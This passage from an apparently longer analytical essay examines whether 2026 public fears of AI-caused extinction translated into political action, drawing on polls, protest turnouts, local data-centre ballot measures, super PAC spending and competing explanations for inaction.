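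Confidence in scientists may also matter. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two experiments on messages saying that scientists agree about AI research. The messages worked more through hope among people who thought scientists could cooperate effectively, and more through beliefs among people who doubted it. But these messages promoted AI research, and nobody yet knows whether warnings work the same way.

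The scripts that Engagious tested opened with problems people already have, such as job losses, data centres and harm to children. They moved on to emerging problems, then to possible catastrophes, and ended with proposed measures such as government testing of AI systems. Engagious concluded that this order works with conservatives and liberals, and with men and women. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by bringing up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* themselves.

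Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would be unrestrained if America held back, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Doubts about China are associated with low support for climate policy, but on AI they led these men to ask for a bigger remedy.

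Engagious does not say how many people took part in the sessions or who paid for them. The sessions help identify which arguments sound ridiculous to people, such as the claim that AI makes its users stupider, which few participants believed of themselves. They can't show how much the measures add to the warning, because Engagious never tested the warning without them and changed several things between July and August.

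To measure whether a warning or a proposed remedy changes action, researchers would need to show one group a warning, a second group the same warning with a remedy, such as a named law or precedent, and a third group neither, then give everyone something real to sign. About 3% of Battiston and colleagues' participants followed a link to a real petition. If a remedy raised that share to 4%, an increase of a third, each group would need about 5,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Studies of a thousand people can show which warnings Americans prefer, but they are much too small to show which ones lead a few more people to act.

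## Has concern about AI turned into political action?

Survey experiments show a few thousand people a warning for a few minutes. In September 2026, eight weeks before the American midterm elections, AI company staff issued a public warning with short timelines. There was no control group, so nobody knows what would have happened without the warning, but the following weeks provide evidence of what people did as well as what they told pollsters.

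### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) reports that he also said people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported him the next day and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

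The fullest account of that week is a blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). It reports that the BBC then asked Coxon for a timeline. He gave two years as the worst case, and six months to a year in a scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Within days, the public had heard two people give timelines ranging from six months to ten years.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to deliberately slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he was not and that he worried instead about losing the AI race. He soon called the fears a hoax.

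### What people told pollsters

Politico published a poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Nearly half (48%) wanted to pause AI development, while 31% wanted to continue it. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing warnings as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

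It is less clear that the warnings changed anyone's mind. SmarterArticles says they moved the poll numbers, but the nearest earlier figure it gives comes from a different question. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might call that a moderate risk but wouldn't call it likely, so the wording alone could explain the ten-point difference. The Politico question also used the word "someday", so it can't show whether people had accepted the short timelines.

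YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to the trend. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would wipe out humanity (45% against 42%). By 2026 the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Almost all of the increase was among liberals, and it opened a political divide on the issue. Two polls three years apart can't show how much of the rise, if any, came in September.

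Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 voters differ more over what to do about AI than over how dangerous it is. In the Politico poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, while 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored a pause. Equal shares of the two groups thought extinction almost certain.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a later poll by Blue Rose Research in which support for stopping AI was higher still. Of just over 2,000 Americans, 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. The imagined button is certain to work, so people who would press it don't have to trust Congress or wonder whether China would stop too. The two pollsters used different wording, so the ten-point gap between wanting a pause and pressing the button proves little.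 If one pollster asked both questions, the gap would roughly measure how many people don't support a pause because they doubt it would work.

### How many people turned out

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | PauseAI and Pull the Plug march, London | 300 |
| 17 September | "Stop the AI Race" rally, San Francisco | two dozen |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI | 1,000 |
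| 5 December | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug march, London | hundreds |

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, described the February march as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The San Francisco rally reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) took place nine days after Coxon resigned. It was the closest thing to an immediate public response, and it was very small. The last two figures come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026).

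PauseAI's November rally was more than three times as large as the February march. SmarterArticles had compared that march with the polls and concluded in October that "nothing happened", which was premature. The protests are hard to compare, though, because they had different organisers and aims. The December march, for example, also opposed the expansion of data centres.

Even so, protest turnout is very small compared with the support for a pause in polls. If one in 10,000 of the American adults who wanted a pause had marched on the same day, more than 12,000 people would have taken part.

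Marching is only one way to take part, but figures for the others are scarce. *Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) mentions tens of thousands of people writing to British MPs, but they were writing about who gets access to private data. Very few people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment followed the link to a real petition. Low participation is also normal. Only about a tenth of Americans had ever contacted an official about climate change, a far older cause, so a shortage of AI activists needs no special explanation unless it is clearly worse than in other causes.

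### Where AI ranked in the election

AI was near the bottom of voters' priorities before the midterms. Gold reported that in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about. Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, had commissioned the poll for his new organisation, which had an interest in AI ranking higher. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

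But estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend heavily on the question asked, as they did in the summer polls. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) gives the lowest figure, from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) gives the highest, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two in between.

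| What pollsters asked about | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What drove people's vote | Cygnal, after the election | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Whether data centre construction was extremely important to their vote | Gallup, 1–19 October | 30%, against 47% for Iran |
| Which issues were among the most important to their vote | AP-NORC, 8–12 October | AI 35%, against 85% for the economy |
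| Whether data centres were a major factor | CBS News exit polls | More than half |

SmarterArticles also cites Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries, in which AI wasn't one of the 16 categories. But Gallup chose the categories, so AI's absence is weak evidence of how people would have answered if asked about it.

### Votes against data centres

In local ballots on 3 November, by contrast, voters in ten states sided against data centre development on 40 of 41 measures (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five outright bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and some other developments.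 Nine of the 40 measures were only advisory, but most had legal force.

Some of the measures were citizens' initiatives, which reach the ballot only after residents collect signatures. This meets a strict definition of mobilisation, and it happened in dozens of places at a time when AI safety marches drew a few hundred people.

Most of these voters probably weren't thinking about superintelligence. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists their worries as water, electricity, noise, land and pressure on the grid. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

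But fears about AI itself may have played some part. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a *Newsweek* webinar that wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres. At the same event Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's chief executive, described focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and some seemed to wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Telling participants that data centres run GPS and Netflix persuaded few, since those services already worked.

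### Candidates and campaign money

Several candidates made AI part of their campaigns. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, where 71% of people wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Garekar (2026) reports in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that Paige Cognetti, in Pennsylvania, compared data centre developers to the companies that had left their mess behind in the state. Abdul El-Sayed went beyond local grievances, running in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary on a platform of AI regulation and public ownership (The New Republic, *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*).

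It is hard to tell whether this won anyone votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so the issue evidently didn't make many of them switch. Democrats also had a very good year for other reasons, so any one of their wins is poor evidence about AI.

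The same problem affects the campaign groups' results. Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Its main rival, Public First (unrelated to the polling firm of that name), supports AI safety rules. The Intercept's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42% of it for or against Alex Bores, who lost. Bores told The Intercept that the money had at least raised the profile of AI as an issue.

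AI super PACs mostly avoided close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Leading the Future may have feared that its support would hurt candidates, or it may have been saving money for later. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (White, 2026) reports that most of the $250 million that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races supported losing candidates.

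Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, but the results don't show that AI decided many races. CBS News reported that data centres mattered to many voters but were not the most important issue.

### Why worried people might do nothing

Fatalism is one of several possible explanations for the gap between 63% in a poll and 1,000 people at a rally, and each leads to different predictions.

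| Explanation | Why people don't act | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | They think nothing would help | The most frightened people support limits less than the moderately worried |
| Low salience | Other problems come first | People vote for limits when a ballot asks only about AI, but choose candidates on other issues |
| Free-riding | They hope others will do the work | Even people who rank AI first and think rules would work rarely march or write |
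| Distrust of both parties | No candidate seems likely to deliver | Worried people prefer ballot measures and protests to helping candidates |
| Beliefs held lightly | They agree with a pollster without having thought much about it | Answers shift with the wording or with what politicians are saying |
| Lack of organisations | Nobody has asked them to do anything | Turnout jumps when established groups start organising |

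Low salience fits the autumn's results best. It predicts both the 40 local votes and the 1% in Cygnal's poll, as well as Republicans who opposed data centres but still voted Republican. In a single Cygnal survey, hardly anyone said AI drove their vote, but people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

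However, the results could also reflect distrust of both parties. A voter who thinks neither party will control AI has to choose between them on another issue, and will then tell a pollster that this issue decided their vote. To separate the two explanations, a pollster could ask voters whether they would switch to a candidate who they were sure would pass a strict AI law. People who say yes care about AI but don't believe the candidates.

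The local votes are limited evidence against fatalism. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". They responded with anger, and where a ballot gave them some control, they used it. But a ban can keep a data centre out of an Ohio town without stopping a company from training superintelligence in another state, so someone could vote for the ban and still believe that nothing will stop superintelligence.

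A stronger test is whether the most frightened people have given up. Landymore attributes fatalism to the 17% who are almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, but they may want a pause more than anyone. The Politico poll asked about both risk and a pause, so comparing the answers would show whether they do. If fatalism is common, support for a pause should rise from people who see little risk to those who see a significant one, then fall among the 17%. If support keeps rising, their fear seems to be making them want action. Annenberg's spring survey suggests that support will keep rising, because the most pessimistic people in it were the most supportive of regulation.

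Free-riding is harder to rule out. Voting against a data centre takes almost no effort once you are in the voting booth, so the local results are weak evidence of who would give up a Saturday for the cause. The closest evidence comes from the cooperation games, but players in those games couldn't pass a law that binds everybody.

SmarterArticles favours the view that people hold their beliefs about extinction lightly, because people who fear AI continue to use it. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, so fear of extinction is not a strong reason to do it. SmarterArticles also points out that convictions about smoking and same-sex marriage produced campaign groups, lawsuits and party platforms. Those took decades to build, though, and most people have been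 hearing about AI extinction for only a few years.

YouGov's trend gives some support to the idea that many people take their opinion of AI from their party. Concern rose among liberals, whose politicians increasingly warn about AI, and stayed flat among conservatives, whose president calls the fears a hoax. But the trend could equally mean that liberals have been hearing more of the evidence.

The explanation that people lacked organisations to join has become easier to test since September. On 20 October the campaign group Irreplaceable held a nationwide walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement, which already have members and know how to organise them. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the protests, where activists also called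 on Congress to regulate AI. Turnout was far higher in November than in mid-September, as we would expect if this explanation were right, but people had also had two more months to absorb the warnings.

Polls that ask people directly why they don't act would help. The closest so far is a British survey by the Digital Futures Institute at King's College London, which Devlin leads. It found that 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Those respondents had low self-efficacy about their own exposure to AI, but people who can't avoid it at work may want a law even more.

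A better poll would find people who see at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI but have never contacted an official about it, and ask them why. The options could include "nothing would help", "other things matter more to me", "I don't trust either party to act" and "nobody has asked me to". Few people will admit that they are leaving the work to others, so researchers would also need an experiment, such as inviting a random half of these people to a meeting near their home. If many came, the main obstacle was probably that nobody had asked them.

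### Do the warnings themselves cause resignation?

Some critics think talk of extinction makes people passive. Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public, and that the story presents AI as the work of geniuses whom nobody else can question. People who also believe that technical progress is more or less a law of nature have little left to decide. Devlin objects to the idea that technology simply arrives and society adapts, because that idea hides the fact that people chose to build the technology.

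Michael Greenstone, an economist who worked on the AP-NORC survey about AI and the environment, said he didn't think there would be "any putting the milk back in the bottle". Someone who hears that from a specialist may reasonably conclude that a campaign to stop AI is a waste of time.

The autumn polls don't show the public deferring as Ball fears, though. In Gold's report, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. After a week of extinction warnings, more Americans wanted to pause than to carry on. Senator Chris Van Hollen responded to the Politico poll by calling for mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Devlin herself writes that powerlessness is feeding resentment, and describes people who are suing, marching and writing to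 their MPs.

Ball and Devlin could still be right about people who have stopped answering surveys, or about the effect of hearing such warnings for ten years. The organisers of the October walkout evidently expected the opposite effect, because their sign-up page quoted Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. They could test this by showing the quotation to a random half of the page's visitors and comparing sign-ups between the two halves.
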